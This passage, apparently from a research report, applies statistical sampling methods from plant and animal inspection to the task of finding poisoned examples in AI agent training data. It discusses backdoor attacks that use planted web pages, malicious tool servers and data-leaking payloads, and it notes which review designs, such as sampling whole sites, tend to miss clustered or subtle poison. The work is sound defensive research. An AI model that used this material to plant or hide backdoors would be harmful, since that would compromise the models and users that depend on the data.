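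That survey's sample was not random, because it relied on hunters who volunteered samples and concentrated on the south of the country. A reviewer who reads the first few hundred rows of a file doesn't have a random sample either. IPPC calls this convenience sampling and says no confidence level can be attached to it. It is riskier with training data than with animals, because an attacker who can guess which rows a reviewer will read can put the poison elsewhere. The reviewer should therefore pick the random seed after receiving the file. If they dislike the result, they shouldn't draw a new sample, which IPPC forbids.

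### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a reviewer reads n examples without making any mistakes and finds no poison. The highest poison rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. The paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

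If a reviewer checks 300 steps from the web dataset without error and finds no poison, the upper limit on the poisoned share is 3/300, or 1%. In a dataset of 45,000 steps, that is 450 poisoned steps. Boisvert and colleagues needed 454 for an attack success rate of 99.1%, so a clean sample of 300 cannot rule out enough poison to make the attack almost certain to work.

Sampling is more promising for the tool-use dataset, where the largest amount of poison that had no effect was 40 trajectories in 4,000, or 1%. According to IPPC's table for a shipment of 4,000 units, an inspector has to check 288 to detect that rate with 95% confidence. A reviewer who could recognize every poisoned trajectory, and found none in a random sample of 288, would have good evidence that the dataset contained less poison than the attack needs.

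The 95% describes the method, not the dataset. It means that the review would catch 95 of every 100 datasets poisoned at that rate. The probability that a particular dataset is clean also depends on how common poisoned datasets are, a distinction that Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, draw for cattle diseases. If a share π of datasets is poisoned and a review catches a share s of those, then

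probability of a clean dataset after finding nothing = (1 − π) / (1 − π + π(1 − s))

Suppose one dataset in ten has 225 poisoned steps among 45,000, and the rest are clean. A given dataset then has a 90% chance of being clean before anyone reviews it. If a reviewer who recognizes every poisoned step reads 600 random steps and finds none, that chance rises to over 99%. If the reviewer recognizes only one poisoned step in ten, it rises to only about 92%, so the reviewer has learned very little. Nobody knows what share of real trajectory datasets are poisoned.

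### Rarer poison and imperfect readers

The first formula is slightly pessimistic for a small dataset, because each clean example that a reviewer sets aside leaves the rest a little richer in poison. If K of the N examples are poisoned and the reviewer reads perfectly, the exact chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Brunner (2020), in *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals*, gives the case of 100 animals, 10 of them infected. A perfect test has to cover 25 animals for a 95% chance of detection, whereas the first formula gives 29.

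For an imperfect reader, a good approximation is

1 − (1 − dn/N)^K

because each of the K poisoned examples has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and a chance of d of being recognized there. The table uses this formula to find how many examples a reviewer has to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The last row is hypothetical, with a dataset about the size of Toucan.

| Dataset | Poisoned | Perfect reader | Recognizes 10% | Recognizes 1% |
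|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tool-use trajectories | 40 | 290 | 2,900 | Reading all gives 33% |
| 4,000 tool-use trajectories | 100 | 120 | 1,200 | Reading all gives 63% |
| 45,000 web steps | 450 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 45,000 web steps | 225 | 600 | 6,000 | Reading all gives 90% |
| 1.5 million trajectories | 250 | 18,000 | 180,000 | Reading all gives 92% |

If the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the number of trajectories a reviewer must read grows with the dataset. A reviewer who recognizes every poisoned example must read about 3/K of the dataset to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, where K is the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned trajectories, that is 3%, or 120 trajectories out of 4,000 but about 44,000 out of 1.5 million. If an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned examples, as experiments on chat models suggest, reading a fixed percentage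 gives a consistent chance of detection across datasets of different sizes. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) warns against inspecting a fixed percentage of every shipment because the confidence level then varies with shipment size, but that warning applies when the share of infested units is what matters.

The value of d depends heavily on how crude the poison is. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), 34 people saw sets of five short inputs and had to pick the one that contained a trigger. They found the clumsiest trigger 97.1% of the time. After the researchers reworded it to sound more natural, people found it 44.1% of the time. For two triggers that were ordinary topics, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. If everyone who didn't recognize the reworded trigger guessed at random, about 30% of participants recognized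 it. At that rate, finding one of 225 poisoned steps would take about 2,000 readings instead of 600.

Those participants knew that every set contained a trigger. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a small pilot in which six doctoral students searched 100 short texts without knowing whether any were poisoned. Two of them found the one poisoned text.

The time needed for 6,000 readings depends on whether each one covers a single step or a whole trajectory. Web steps, at two minutes each, would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work. Coding trajectories of the average length in Orchard-SWE, at 66 minutes each, would take 6,600 hours, or more than three and a half years.

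Sampling single steps instead of whole trajectories doesn't reduce the amount of reading. Suppose Orchard-SWE had 100 poisoned trajectories with one harmful step each. A perfect reader would need to read about 3,200 trajectories, which contain about 150,000 steps. A reader who sampled steps individually would still need about 150,000, because the poison rate per step is the rate per trajectory divided by the average number of steps in a trajectory. They would also miss the earlier steps that might show an action to be improper.

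### Poison that a reviewer always misses

A reviewer who reads all 45,000 steps and recognizes one poisoned step in a hundred has a 90% chance of catching the attack. This calculation assumes that each of the 225 poisoned steps is an independent chance to notice something. But an attacker may use the same trigger and payload in all of them, and a reviewer who mistakes the first privacy notice for small print will probably make the same mistake with the other 224.

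In the extreme case, a reviewer either recognizes every copy or none. If q is the probability that they can recognize this kind of poison at all, then

chance of finding it = q × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

and no amount of reading can raise the chance above q. With 225 poisoned steps, a reader who has an independent 10% chance of noticing each one is practically certain to catch the attack by reading the whole dataset. A reader with a 10% chance of knowing what to look for still has only a 10% chance.

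Most reviewers are probably somewhere between these extremes, since their attention varies even when the poisoned examples are all alike. Brunner describes a similar weakness in disease testing, where mild infections are much easier to miss, although people generally assume that a test detects every infection equally well. Granite Guardian was close to the worst case because it caught none of the poisoned steps from planted pages, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

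A developer can use reviewers with different knowledge instead of having one reviewer read more. One might know the shop's policies, another which servers the company owns, and another how prompt injections work. If each had an independent 10% chance of recognizing the attack, the three together would have about a 27% chance, which is still low but higher than any one of them could reach by reading more.

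### Poison from one site or tool

Poison that comes from one planted page or one malicious tool is clustered, but this doesn't lower the chance of finding it if reviewers draw individual examples at random. Every poisoned example has the same chance of being in the sample, no matter which examples are next to it in the file. The statistical literature is a little confusing on this point. IPPC's standard says that clustering always lowers the chance of finding an infestation. A comment that IPPC published on a draft of the standard correctly objects that the formulas still hold if inspectors draw individual units at random, however the infested ones are arranged.

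Clustered poisoned steps are easier to miss when a reviewer samples whole groups of steps instead of individual ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 steps from each of 450 websites, and all 225 poisoned steps come from three of the sites. A reviewer who recognizes every poisoned step they read has a 95% chance of finding at least one if they draw 600 steps individually at random. If they instead read all 600 steps from six randomly chosen sites, the chance is only 4%, because the six must include one of the three poisoned sites.

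Reading several steps from each trajectory is a milder version of the same mistake. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a correction called the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of items read from each group, and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The reviewer has to read D times as many items to get the same information as from independent draws. If they read 10 steps from each of 60 trajectories and ρ is 0.4, D is 4.6, and the 600 steps are worth about 130 independent ones. Stevenson reports that values above 0.4 are uncommon in disease studies. Such values could be more common in poisoned data, since a planted page may mislead an agent in much the same way on every visit. Long NNetNav runs are also stored as several overlapping demonstrations,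 which makes the steps more alike.

### Sampling by source, tool or action

Clustering can also help a reviewer who knows where the clusters are likely to be. The reviewer can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the dataset into groups and drawing examples from every group. IPPC says this almost always improves detection when it is feasible.

The merged dataset of Song and colleagues has about 1.3 million trajectories. Only 500 come from SWE-Gym, but the training mixture draws heavily on them. If 100 of those 500 were poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 trajectories from the whole dataset would have a 21% chance of including at least one. A random sample of 14 from the SWE-Gym trajectories alone would have a 95% chance.

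The benefit depends on how well the groups match the attack. Xu and colleagues trained on 79,300 Toucan trajectories with tool calls, which come from 495 tool servers and average 160 per server. Suppose 100 of these trajectories are poisoned, and a reviewer who recognizes every poisoned trajectory they read has time for 990. The table compares drawing all 990 at random with drawing two from each server.

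| Where the 100 poisoned trajectories come from | 990 at random | Two from each server |
|---|---|---|
| One server with 160 trajectories | 72% | 86% |
| 100 servers with 160 trajectories each, one poisoned per server | 72% | 72% |
| One popular server with 1,600 trajectories | 72% | 12% |

Drawing two trajectories from each server works well against a small malicious server and does no harm if the attacker spreads the poison out. It works badly against a popular server, because two trajectories are a tiny part of 1,600. A sensible compromise is to draw two from every server, then more from the largest ones in proportion to their size.

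By the same logic, grouping by website is worth doing for NNetNav, where each live site supplied hundreds of demonstrations, but would achieve nothing for BrowserForge, which collected one trajectory per site.

Grouping steps by action can be far more effective. The data-leaking web payload used the outside-call action that Boisvert and colleagues had added to the agent. The clean steps came from an existing dataset whose agent lacked that action, so presumably none of them contains it. Counting actions by type would then put all 454 poisoned steps in their own group, and reading one of them would be enough to make a reviewer suspicious.

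Real datasets will rarely separate so neatly, but grouping still helps when the group includes some clean trajectories. If 400 clean trajectories and 100 poisoned ones sent data to outside servers, the reviewer would need to read only 14 of these 500 for a 95% chance of finding poison, compared with about 120 from the full dataset of 4,000. If every clean trajectory also sent data out, grouping would not reduce the number to read. Grouping would also fail to isolate the payload that redirected the agent to an attacker's website, assuming the agent got there with its normal action for opening a page.

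Reading only the suspicious groups is called targeted sampling. Meletis and colleagues see unequal risk as an opportunity, because testing the most likely cases first gets more from the same amount of work. But the IPPC points out that a targeted sample can't support any statement about the rest of the shipment. A reviewer who reads 500 outgoing calls and finds nothing can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the rate of poison in the whole dataset. They need a separate random sample for that, and they should keep the two sets of results apart.

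### Common problems

Samples are much better at measuring widespread problems. While building AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain inspected trajectories from an early draft and found that fewer than one in ten of the attacked trajectories were labeled correctly. They rewrote the labeling rules before accepting any data. At that error rate, a reviewer who read two attacked trajectories at random would have had a 99% chance of finding a mistake.

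Their later audit of 1,200 trajectories found 99.6% accuracy, or about five mistakes, which puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at roughly 0.9%. Almost any user of the dataset would accept that rate for ordinary labeling errors, but 0.9% of a 45,000-step dataset is about 400 steps, nearly enough to create a reliable web backdoor if all of them were poisoned.

Li and colleagues' full audit of ATBench found that about a quarter of the unsafe trajectories needed corrections to their detailed labels, and that five trajectories in the full set had a wrong overall verdict. A random sample of 100 unsafe trajectories would have estimated the share needing label corrections to within about nine percentage points. But a random sample of 100 from the full set would have had a 59% chance of missing all five wrong verdicts.

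At any poison rate, crude poison is easier to find than subtle poison, and it is easier still when there is a lot of it. Even at the lower poison rate that Syros and colleagues used, about a sixth of the mixture was poisoned, so a random sample of seventeen trajectories would have a 95% chance of including a poisoned one, usually with reasoning that revealed the trigger. Reviewing a random sample for an hour or two can catch a careless attacker's work, along with broken tool calls, duplicated tasks and wrong labels, though it may not stop a careful attacker.

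### Planted test examples

All of these calculations need a value for d, and the only direct way to get one is to test the reviewer. A developer can do this by planting examples in a copy of the dataset, just as they would to test an automated screener.

*GREAT* (2025) uses this design to test a language model on chat data. The researchers mixed 50 poisoned samples with 450 clean ones, had GPT-5.2 judge each of them, and measured both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. A person can take the same test. With a measured d, the rule of three becomes

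upper limit on the poison rate ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted steps, d is about 60%. If they then read 600 real steps and find no poisoned ones, the upper limit is 0.83%, or 375 steps in 45,000, compared with 225 for a perfect reader.

Planting 50 examples gives only a rough estimate of a low detection rate. If the reviewer finds 5 of the 50, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. The number of readings they would need to find one of 225 poisoned steps could then range from about 2,700 to 18,000. A cautious developer would plan for the higher number or plant more examples.

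The test can also overstate a reviewer's skill, because people who come across poison every few minutes stay alert for it. In the *GREAT* test set, one sample in ten was poisoned, whereas the smallest web attack that had any effect poisoned one step in 200. It is better to scatter the planted examples thinly through weeks of normal work, without telling reviewers when they will appear.

The result of a review also depends on what the reviewer knows about the attack. *GREAT* first tests an auditor with only general knowledge of backdoors, then auditors that know more about the attack. If a developer shows reviewers sample poison before the test, the result measures how well they find that poison. Testing reviewers who have seen no samples is a better guide to how they would do against a real attacker, who won't provide any.
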